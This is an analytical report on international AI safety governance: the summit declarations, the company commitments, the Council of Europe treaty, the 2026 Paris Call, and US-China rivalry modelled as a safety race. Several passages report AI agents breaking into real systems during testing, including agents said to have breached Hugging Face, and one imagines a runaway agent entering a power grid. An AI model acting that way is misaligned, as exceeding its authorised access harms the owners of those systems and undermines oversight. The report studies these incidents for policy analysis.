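Cihon and colleagues call the underlying problem a dilemma between breadth and depth. An agreement rarely starts with both many members and demanding rules, because each new member can ask for weaker rules. In *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports that Baerbock told an audience in Geneva that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible".

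A club with strict rules can reduce danger more than a universal body with weak ones, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a strict rule halves the danger from every developer it covers, and a weak rule cuts it by a tenth. A club that applies the strict rule to 90% of frontier development removes 45% of the danger, while a universal body with the weak rule removes 10%. The club does better until its share of development falls below 20%. That could happen if training gets much cheaper, or if developers move to countries outside the club to escape its rules. Strict rules may encourage such moves, so a club would eventually have to recruit the countries where developers are likely to go.

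The agreements on trade and on the ozone layer both added members and tightened their rules over time. A club could try to do the same with AI, but late joiners would be accepting standards they had no part in writing, which many of the 118 countries object to. Starting with everyone avoids this problem, though a weak first agreement may set the pattern for later ones. Governments could also split the subject into several treaties, for example on testing, incident reports or chips, and let each state begin with the ones it can accept. This would involve more countries early, but states could skip the treaty that mattered most.

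All of these approaches work best when the other states can do without the reluctant ones. The Paris Agreement on climate change needed the United States, and its negotiators kept legal obligations to a minimum largely so that the country could join without a Senate vote. The United States left anyway. A smaller climate treaty that included the United States would have faced the same pressure to limit obligations. The states most likely to resist strict AI rules include those that host the frontier developers, so a club that left out 190 countries might still have to weaken its standards to keep the two or three it needs.

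## What have states agreed to so far, and how binding is it?

Governments have so far avoided choosing between a strict body with limited membership and a weak one open to all countries. Since 2023 they have signed a series of texts on AI safety, but almost none of these creates a legal duty. The EU's AI Act is binding, but only within the EU. The main American initiatives of September 2026, a dialogue with China and an accord with six companies, impose no legal duties.

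For each text, the table shows who signed it, what signatories must do, who checks that they do it, and what happens if they don't. Most of the texts stayed open to new signatories, so each signatory count is dated.

| Text | Who signed | What they must do | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China (November 2023) | Work together to identify risks; make their own policies | Nobody | Nothing |
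| Seoul ministerial statement | 27 countries and the EU, without China (May 2024) | Work towards shared risk thresholds | Nobody | Nothing |
| Seoul company commitments | 16 companies (May 2024) | Publish a safety framework; hold back models whose risks they can't keep below their own thresholds | Mostly the company itself | No formal penalty |
| Paris summit statement | 58 countries plus international bodies, without the US and UK (February 2025) | Cooperate on open, inclusive and sustainable AI | Nobody | Nothing |
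| New Delhi declaration | 88 countries and international organisations, including the US and China (February 2026) | Cooperate voluntarily on access, skills and trustworthy AI | Nobody | Nothing |
| Council of Europe convention | Nine states and the EU (September 2024); not in force at the end of 2025 | Once in force, protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public bodies use AI, and address the risks from private use | National oversight bodies; a conference of the parties reads reports | Parties negotiate; no sanctions |
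| Call for Control | Leaders from 20 states and the European Commission (21 September 2026) | Nothing specific; they ask companies and UN members to act | Nobody | Nothing |
| Paris Call | Six states and ten companies (9 November 2026) | Develop common evaluations; share warnings; developers must be able to shut models down | Independent evaluators "where appropriate" | Nothing |
| Bridgetown request | Nobody; Guterres made it to UN members (23 November 2026) | Develop a risk management framework within a year | Undecided | Undecided |

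### The summit declarations

The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, as they have few later documents on AI safety. The signatories agreed that frontier models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, whether by accident or on purpose. They also agreed to identify the risks together, after which each government would make its own policies. Critics called the summit "worthy but toothless" (Fortune, 2024). The critics had a point, but governments did keep the promises that were easy to observe by meeting again and commissioning the International AI Safety Report.

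At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU signed a statement on making AI systems safer, according to Agence Europe's *At AI Seoul Summit, Member States and internet multinationals make safety commitments*. The ministers went further than Bletchley by aiming, before the 2025 summit in France, to develop proposals for shared thresholds, the levels of risk at which a frontier model would be too dangerous without safeguards.

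The AI Action Summit, which France and India chaired in Paris in February 2025, set no such thresholds. The French president's office published the *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), which is mostly about access, sustainability and trust. According to Europe 1's *Sommet de Paris*, signatories also wanted to prevent a few companies from dominating the market. The summit set up an observatory, led by the International Energy Agency, to study AI's energy use. Its *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) covers only civil uses of AI, as the earlier summit texts did.

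The United States and Britain both refused to sign the statement in Paris, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice-President JD Vance warned there that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Satisfying both in one document would have been hard, because the detail Britain wanted would probably have looked more like regulation to the Americans.

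Reports disagree about how many signed. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) gives 58 countries and Europe 1 gives 61, while Reporters Without Borders' *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action* counts 62 signatories. The discrepancy probably comes from a list issued by the Élysée, which numbers countries and organisations in one sequence. The Vatican is number 58, followed by UNESCO, the UN, the European Commission and the African Union Commission. The list then continues to 73 with research institutes, campaign groups and the company Hugging Face. The higher counts probably include some of the international bodies listed just after the Vatican.

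Reporters Without Borders welcomed a reference to the integrity of information but complained that the signatories had committed to no concrete measures. The New Delhi summit a year later, which was about spreading the benefits of AI, also produced few concrete commitments. By 21 February 2026, 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed its declaration, including the United States, Britain and China. The declaration describes its main initiatives as voluntary, which probably made it easier for the United States to join.

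Over four summits, the number of signatories grew while attention to frontier safety shrank. This fits the dilemma between breadth and depth that Cihon and colleagues described, but the hosts' priorities probably mattered at least as much. Britain called a summit about catastrophic risk, France wanted investment, and India wanted wider access for developing countries.

### Did companies keep their Seoul promises?

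The most specific promises of the early summits came from companies. In Seoul, 16 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nordot reported that China's Zhipu.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates also signed. The UK government published supporting statements from company leaders, including Zhipu.ai's chief executive. Zhipu.ai made the same promises as its American rivals, although the Chinese government did not sign the ministers' statement.

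Each company agreed to identify the severe risks its models might pose, to set thresholds above which those risks would be intolerable, and to publish a framework explaining both before the Paris summit. It also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. Fortune pointed out that the agreement was not legally binding and did not define any thresholds.

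Because each company sets its own thresholds, the promise is very hard to break. Suppose two companies each build a model with a 5% chance of causing a disaster. The company with a 1% threshold must hold its model back, while the one with a 10% threshold may release. Both have kept the promise, but the more cautious company has lost sales. It could raise its threshold to 10% and release the model the next day. If it published the change, outsiders would learn something from it but could not call it a violation.

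The promise to publish a framework is easier to check. The research organisation METR counted 12 companies that had published frontier safety policies by March 2025, all of them among the 20 that had signed the commitments by then. Some of the 12 published only just in time or slightly late. Some of the other eight may have published documents that METR did not count as safety policies.

Nobody used the Paris summit to ask about the companies that had no framework. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the British defence and security institute RUSI, criticises the organisers for leaving follow-up on the frameworks off the programme. Voluntary promises depend heavily on embarrassing those who break them. Companies had chosen the summit as their own deadline, so it was the natural moment for governments to compare the frameworks and name the companies that had none.

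It is much less clear whether companies have kept the promise to hold back dangerous models. To check, outsiders would need to see a company's internal tests, know which threshold it applied at the time, and find out what it decided, and few can do any of this. If a company does delay a model, that is also weak evidence that the commitments worked, because it might have done so anyway to avoid a lawsuit or an embarrassing failure.

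According to Agence Europe, legislation was already pushing the companies to monitor and reduce risks. If so, some would have written safety frameworks even without the Seoul promise. But the promise may also have influenced EU rules, since the EU's 2025 code of practice calls for a similar framework. The AI Office can enforce the legal duties behind the code, so part of the Seoul promise now has the force of law for companies that sell frontier models in Europe. Signatories that sell nothing there can more easily disregard it.

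### The only treaty

The Council of Europe's convention on AI is the only text in the table written as a treaty. It opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU signed it that day. Others have signed since. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 members and is separate from the EU. Non-members can also join the convention.

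A state that signs a treaty must not defeat its purpose while deciding whether to ratify, which means giving formal consent to be bound. It does not yet have to carry the treaty out. The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members. It enters into force on the first day of the month following a three-month wait after that requirement is met. If the requirement were met on 10 December 2026, for example, it would enter into force on 1 April 2027. At the end of 2025, more than a year after it opened for signature, the convention still had fewer than five ratifications.

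Even in force, the convention would do little about frontier models. Besides its exemptions for national security, defence and most research, it has another large one for companies. Its duties apply directly to public authorities and companies acting for them. For all other companies, each party declares whether it will apply the same duties or address the risks in another way. A government that chooses the second option could rely on its existing laws, as long as they respect the convention's aims.

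Each party must assess the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and keep those assessments up to date. It must also consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban, but it decides for itself which uses those are. Campaigners can cite these obligations against a government in its own courts or parliament, but the obligations don't include a standard for testing a model that can help design a pathogen.

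Monitoring is also light. Each party must have at least one independent domestic body to oversee compliance, and must report to a conference of all the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. The parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. There are no inspections, and the conference cannot impose sanctions.

The convention could still matter in countries with no AI law, where joining would oblige the government to adopt some measures. It would change much less inside the EU, which plans to carry it out through the AI Act. The United States signed it under President Biden, but an administration that fears excessive regulation seems unlikely to ratify it.

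### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

By the autumn of 2026, AI agents had broken into real systems during tests, and governments had again become more specific about frontier models. On 21 September, the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched a short statement at the UN in New York, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The Call names 22 leaders from 20 states and the European Commission. Counts of 21 or 22 countries also circulate, probably because the Call stayed open for endorsement and two of the original signatures were Finnish.

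The leaders made three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
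- UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

In the first request, the leaders asked the companies to make a test mandatory for all companies, which only a government can do. Most of the endorsers run governments that could propose such a law at home, but the Call does not commit them to doing so.

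The third request goes further than any of the summit declarations because it specifies what a new institution would do. Setting standards and enabling verification would cover much of what Ho and colleagues wanted from their Advanced AI Governance Organization. The power to convene governments is newer. They might meet when a model reached a certain level of skill at cyberattack, for example, even if no one had yet used it to cause harm. The evidence that a model had reached that level would usually be inside a company, so the institution would need a right to see test results to know when to call a meeting.

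The list does not include enforcement. States would meet and then decide for themselves what to do. The omission may have been deliberate, because states are more willing to join a body that cannot punish them. The leaders also asked others only to *explore* creating the body, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement creates no agency, thresholds or testing regime. Governments would have to negotiate these.

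The signatories included countries outside the West, such as Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States, China, Britain or France. According to the UN panel's figures, the endorsing states accounted for at most 13 of the 107 notable AI models in 2025. The Call is good evidence that many governments want an institution, but it provides almost no evidence that these include the governments the institution would mainly have to deal with.

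Guterres supported it the same day and repeated the request for an institution, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

### The Paris Call

Seven weeks later, on 9 November, Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, mostly by video. The meeting produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which participants presented as a way to act on earlier promises, including those made in Seoul and in the Call for Control.

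The safer count of signatories to the Paris declaration for 9 and 10 November is six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* both give these totals. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies. It leaves out Sakana AI and adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, whose leaders all took part in the meeting, so it probably mixes participants with signatories. Some reports give seven companies, which is the number whose executives attended.

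According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), the French presidency said that companies had never before made commitments of this kind towards a coordinated international response. That claim is overstated, since 16 companies, including Google and Meta, had already made commitments in Seoul. The signatories in Paris included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google or Meta. The United States, which has more power over those three signatories than any other government, joined the discussion through its treasury secretary but did not sign. China did not sign either.

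The promises vary widely in strength. Governments, researchers and developers commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, covering cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They also agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold test methods and stress test results. This would help countries that cannot test models themselves and let outsiders compare different companies' results, which the Seoul frameworks made difficult.

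The developers were more cautious about independent evaluation, which they will support "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistently with existing practices and arrangements. A company that refuses evaluators access could argue that access was not appropriate or had never been its practice. Developers and governments together promise strict compliance with safety standards, but only those that national authorities have established or recognised, so the promise has no effect where a country has no such standards.

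In their firmest promise, developers commit to fail-safe mechanisms for stopping any model within their control, "including during training and internal use". Covering models before release fills a gap in the Council of Europe convention, which matters because much of the danger from a frontier model may arise then. The promise does not cover models that the developer has already published. Developers only acknowledge the risk that people will strip the safeguards out of open models, and they want to preserve the benefits of openness.

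Hugging Face, which was breached in the summer, and OpenAI both signed the Call. In a repeat of that breach, an agent in training at one signatory would break into the systems of another. The first company has promised to have a way of stopping the agent, but it has not promised to report the breach by any deadline. Signatories only "recognize the value" of sharing information about serious incidents and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help. The victim might want compensation, but governments have only recognised that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders, and have not yet changed it. Governments did commit to confidential channels for whistleblowers, which might help an employee who had seen the problem coming.

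CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Call was too weak, and Stanciuc points out that it sets no shared risk limits. Ministers in Seoul had set out to develop such limits two and a half years earlier. The companies' Seoul text at least included a condition under which they would not build or deploy a model. The Paris Call requires them to be able to stop a model but does not specify when they must do so.

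Governments could give the Call more force by allowing companies to sell models in their markets only if they follow its principles. This would resemble the import bans in jurisdictional certification, but would apply to companies rather than states. The signed text includes no such condition, and France would find it difficult to impose one alone, because the AI Act sets common rules for the whole EU market and a member state generally can't keep out a product that meets them. The EU could change those rules, and few frontier companies would want to lose so large a market. But dpa-AFX's *KI-Risiken* notes that the list of participants included no official EU representative and asks whether Macron was bypassing the EU.

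Some participating governments have their own plans. Britain wants to make AI a leading subject of its G20 presidency in 2027 and to offer the expertise of its AI Security Institute, according to Libnanews. Japan's prime minister supported more exchanges on assessing risk but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. Such differences are compatible with comparing test results but harder to reconcile with a universal standard.

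### The request from Bridgetown

At the Bridgetown summit in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres called for a multilateral risk framework within a year. No state has yet signed anything as a result. The UN envoy has said that the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation.

It might then resemble NIST's voluntary risk management framework. But Guterres also wants independent oversight, which is hard to reconcile with the envoy's description because overseers without legal powers can examine only what a company or government agrees to show them. They could still be useful if enough developers agreed and the overseers named those that refused.

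The General Assembly could endorse such a framework, but its resolutions on a subject like this are recommendations. Like a technical standard, the framework would be binding only if a law or contract required compliance. The Security Council can bind every UN member, and it met on AI in September 2026, but the United States and China each have a veto.

Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, and his deadline is in November 2027, so he will not be in office to see the request through. His successor's main opportunities to persuade governments will be the Global Dialogue in New York in May and Britain's G20 presidency. The successor will also have to decide how far to pursue the institution that the Call for Control proposed. A framework would be quicker to agree on, but someone would have to keep it up to date, and nobody has yet said who would do that.

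## Why have the United States and China not joined a common regime?

American and Chinese companies build most frontier models, so a universal standard would achieve little without both governments. Both signed the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations, but neither has accepted binding international checks on its own developers. Some of the reasons would apply to any two rivals, while others come from what these two governments want.

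### When does cutting corners pay?

Suppose two states, A and B, can each keep a safety standard or cut it. The numbers below are A's scores, and B faces the same choice.

| A's choice | If B keeps the standard | If B cuts it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it | 4 | 1 |
| Cut it (first version) | 5 | 2 |
| Cut it (second version) | 3 | 2 |

In the first version, a state that cuts alone gets ahead of its rival and scores 5. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, so both states cut and each scores 2. Inspection therefore has to come with a penalty. Only cheaters who are caught are penalized, so the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught must exceed the 1 point gained by cutting. If inspectors catch half of cheaters, the penalty must exceed 2 points. If they catch a tenth, it must exceed 10, which is twice the best score in the game.

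In the second version, a state that cuts alone still gets ahead but risks losing control of its own system, so it scores only 3. Let p be the probability A assigns to B keeping the standard. A's expected payoff is 4p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 3p, if it keeps the standard and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, if it cuts. Keeping the standard is therefore better when p is above 50%. At 40%, A expects 2.2 from keeping and 2.4 from cutting, so it cuts. At 60%, it expects 2.8 and 2.6, so it keeps the standard. An inspector who raised A's estimate from 40% to 60% would change A's decision without threatening anyone.

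Governments may disagree about which version they are in. If B's leaders believe they are in the first, they will cut, and A will then cut too, even if its leaders worry much more about accidents.

President Trump has made remarks that fit both versions. On 20 November 2026 he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026). SI stands for super intelligence, his administration's name for AI in general. At the same press conference he said the technology "may be too super", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

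### Rivals, enmity and information

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race to build the first powerful AI in which there can be more than two teams and safety is a matter of degree. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its system is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

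A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, each of the n teams chooses a safety level of s = μ/(n × e), capped at 1 (full safety), where μ is the importance of skill and e is the enmity between teams. More teams make each one less cautious, because a team's own caution only matters if it wins, and it wins less often against more rivals. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose 0.5, which leaves a 50% chance of disaster. Three teams each choose a third, which raises the chance to 67%. Halving the enmity between two teams makes both fully safe. A larger μ also helps, because skill then decides the race more than corner-cutting does.

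The result on information is less intuitive. For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 4, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% |
| Its own skill | 8% |
| Everyone's skill | 23% |

When everyone's skill is public, the leading team chooses a level of safety equal to its lead divided by e, again up to a maximum of 1. If it chose a higher level, the runner-up would gain by cutting safety enough to overtake it. Two teams that know they are evenly matched therefore take almost no care. In this model, disaster is least likely when teams know nobody's skill, including their own. Knowing rivals' skill is not always worse than knowing only one's own, since both give a 67% chance of disaster when μ = 1.

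The model is about information on *skill*, so this is not an argument against inspections. An inspector would report on safety, which the teams in the model cannot observe or make binding promises about. In practice, though, a thorough safety test also shows how capable an AI model is.

The leader's formula is also relevant to American controls on chip exports. A bigger lead lets the leader be more careful, which favours the controls if American companies would use the extra time for safety. But the controls may also increase enmity. If they widened the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and raised enmity (e) from 0.4 to 0.6, the leader would choose the same level of safety as before, 0.5. The model is too simple to produce forecasts, but it suggests that governments should consider both effects.

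### Why Washington rejects a world regulator

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". A day earlier, Trump had told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons with an AI verification system. So the administration can accept international verification, at least of other technologies, but it objects to outsiders having authority over American AI.

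The administration's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) gives some of the reasons. It argues that international bodies, including the UN, the OECD and the G7, have promoted burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

The United States has good reasons to hesitate before joining a common regime. A rule that delays an American model by six months also delays any benefits the model would bring to medicine or industry. If China ignores the rule, the United States also loses six months of its lead. The rule would probably constrain the United States more than China, because American journalists, courts and whistleblowers would make a secret violation harder to hide. Inspectors are still bad at finding undeclared datacentres, so the United States might comply for years without learning that China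 had broken the rule.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also argues that American companies have to stay ahead because their models are the best protection against dangerous Chinese ones, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This is plausible for cyberattacks, where a better model can find a weakness before an attacker does. But Frudd quotes him as saying that any AI-based attack "comes from these, the Chinese models", which is wrong, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face that summer belonged to OpenAI. Bessent had told CNBC in September that OpenAI's management was responsible for that incident, and that AI companies could slow down whenever they liked.

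Supporters of common rules can also reply that the leading country has the most to gain from a limit that both sides keep, because the limit holds its rival in second place. This argument holds only if compliance can be verified, and the American objection is largely that the limit isn't verifiable.

At home, the administration has relied on promises from companies. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It overlaps with what many other governments want, since the leaders behind the Call for Control had asked for independent evaluators eight days earlier. But the accord is voluntary and American courts cannot enforce it, so it gives China little reason to expect American companies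 to keep it and does little to raise p in the second game.

Trump's position softened somewhat in November. After meeting Chinese President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, he said they both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but he would refuse rules that destroyed trillions of dollars of value. On the same trip he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. These remarks are consistent if he is willing to make a deal with China but not to accept the authority of a world body.

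### What Beijing supports

China presents itself as a supporter of global governance. In July 2025, three days after the American plan came out, it published a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan. The plan treats the UN as the main channel for governing AI and backs the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue. It also calls for risk assessments, stricter management of riskier systems, sharing of information about threats, and emergency responses. But most of the points are about subjects such as infrastructure, data and training for developing countries. The plan sets no compute or capability threshold and proposes no inspectors.

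China has a reasonable case for this approach. Premier Li Qiang warned at the plan's launch that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. Many of the 118 countries that had joined none of the seven initiatives outside the UN would agree with him. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese resolution on helping countries build AI capacity, which more than 140 states co-sponsored.

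The approach also suits China's interests. Every state has one vote in the General Assembly, where China has many friends, and the Assembly's resolutions on AI don't bind anyone. A norm in favour of sharing technology would make American chip controls harder to defend. China also has a reason to dislike limits on compute, because a cap imposed while the United States is ahead might keep China behind. Supporting the UN in general is also much easier for China than admitting foreign inspectors to its datacentres, which the action plan does not offer to do.

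In July 2026 China launched its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Li had proposed a year earlier with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. In 2025 officials discussed the proposal with representatives of more than 30 countries, including Russia, South Africa, Qatar, South Korea and Germany, at a meeting that did not commit anyone to join. China's stated aims were practical cooperation on innovation, help for developing countries, and closer alignment of rules and technical standards. The proposal did not give the organisation power to inspect developers or punish states.

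Sceptics in Washington are likely to see the organisation as a way to spread Chinese technology and standards. The American action plan had already promised to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. Even if this suspicion is unfair, the United States is unlikely to accept common rules through an organisation that China designed and that is based in Shanghai. The organisation may still be useful to a country that mainly wants cheap models and training. The safety risk is that two groups of countries adopt different technical standards, each easier for the leading member's own companies to meet.

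The two governments also mean different things by safety. China's rules of August 2023 require many companies that offer chatbots to the public to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Much of this testing covers content, including whether answers conflict with "core socialist values". An American government that objects to foreign codes of conduct will not agree to such tests. A common standard would have to cover only dangers that both governments recognise, such as AI helping someone make a pathogen.

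### The dialogue and the incident channel

The first formal US-China talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, went badly partly because the two sides sent different kinds of delegates. The US sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, according to the think tank Brookings. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* attributes this to different aims, with American officials wanting to manage specific risks and China seeing the talks more as a way to stabilise relations in general.

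Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI before the new dialogue. The Geneva channel did not survive the change of government in Washington, mainly because of how it had been staffed.

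Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to try again to hold a dialogue on AI, as SCMP (2026) reported. Four months later, Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng held the first session during talks in New York and Washington, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The dialogue is now part of the two countries' regular trade consultations. This gives it senior leaders who meet often, but also makes it easier for either side to use AI safety as a bargaining chip in a tariff dispute.

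After Xi's state visit, the U.S. and Chinese governments published slightly different accounts of what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both.

| | White House (25 September) | Chinese government (26 September) |
|---|---|---|
| Name | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
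| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House announced that the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term. A spokesperson for China's foreign ministry said more carefully that China respects the American wording, according to the news outlet 羊城派's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026). It is awkward that the two sides described even this differently, though the name itself hardly matters. Trump said that he and Xi had spent little time on AI, and most of that on the new name, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*.

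Neither government defined what counts as an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. The texts don't name the officials who would answer a call.

Kratsios said as soon as the dialogue was announced that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

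### How would the channel work?

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, and the agent gets into the computers that run a Chinese city's power grid. Chinese engineers notice the intrusion and trace it to servers in the United States. Beijing has to decide quickly whether this is an accident or the start of an attack, so it uses the channel to ask.

An American official asked about an AI incident may not know what happened. After the Hugging Face attack of 11 to 13 July, OpenAI took until 20 July to find that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its technical report. A government can't reassure a rival about an incident its own companies have not yet noticed or reported. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need to make large AI companies report serious incidents at home, then agree on how serious an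 incident must be before one government tells the other. He suggested an agent's unauthorised access to websites as a likely trigger, and said the work would probably need dedicated technical staff.

If the company finds the agent within an hour and shuts it down, China will want evidence. The best evidence is the agent's logs, but these would show how a leading American model breaks into a power grid, which is the kind of information Washington wants to keep secret. Triolo thinks the channel's durability depends on how it protects such information. The model by Armstrong and colleagues suggests another drawback to sharing the logs, since China could also learn from them how capable the American AI is.

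A government could also abuse the channel by calling a deliberate attack an accident. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. This distinction helps in deciding whom to call, but the affected country may be unable to tell an accident from an attack. Sisson thinks both leaders should be told quickly about incidents that affect nuclear command systems.

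Even so, it is better for the American government to tell China about the runaway agent than to stay silent. A report made before China finds the agent is fairly good evidence of an accident, because an attacker would have little reason to give a warning.

### What came out of Shenzhen

Bessent expected that in the next round of talks the two countries would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. He had also told CNBC that he wanted protocols on runaway agents and on non-state groups that misuse AI. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November.

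The most specific result was about the armed forces. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major" military actions. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks included this. The two commitments differ slightly. A drone that picked and shot at its own target would break the first, but perhaps not the second unless the attack counted as major. An officer who approved 200 targets in an hour because a machine recommended them would satisfy both. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders could come to rely on machines in this way under the pressure of war. He pointed out that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents.

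An agreement on autonomous weapons would also be very hard to verify, because the difference between a weapon that waits for human approval and one that doesn't may be a software setting. Meanwhile, both sides are automating. On 30 September, the US defence secretary announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ. He told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal limits, but when asked what the minimum was, he said they had not discussed definitions (張, 2026, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*). Xi called for closer coordination on AI risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

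The formal dialogue was a separate meeting. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, an article on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reported that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November, but this does not show that the teams met or agreed on anything. The leaders discussed AI in November as promised, but the Shenzhen meeting did not produce a published definition of an incident or any text for the guardrails.

### Can rivals start with narrow dangers?

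On one reading of this record, rivalry rules out common standards. Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, thinks the September results may be close to the most the two countries can achieve together. He believes cooperation is difficult for both because the United States leads but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Kyle Chan of Brookings considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

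The chip dispute supports this reading. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Bessent, who leads the talks on AI safety, therefore also heads a department that helped write a rule meant to hold back Chinese AI.

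Another view is that rivals can agree on narrow dangers first. Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition. Another Tsinghua analysis, summarised by the newsletter aisafetychina, calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and suggests technical exchanges on testing, joint exercises and a channel for incidents.

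The events of 2026 give this view some support. Before the September summit, Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Two months later he announced joint guardrails, despite the chip dispute and a spying scandal that had forced out the head of Nvidia. But announcing guardrails is easy, and neither government has yet accepted a rule that requires it to give up something it wanted.

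Both readings can be right because they concern different rules. Neither country gains much if the other loses control of an AI agent, or if a terrorist uses a model to make a pathogen, so rules about these dangers resemble the second game. A limit on training looks much more like the first, at least to leaders who believe that whoever wins AI wins everything. The narrow approach is probably the right way to begin. However, there is little evidence so far that small agreements lead to larger ones, and the Geneva talks lapsed despite the Lima understanding.

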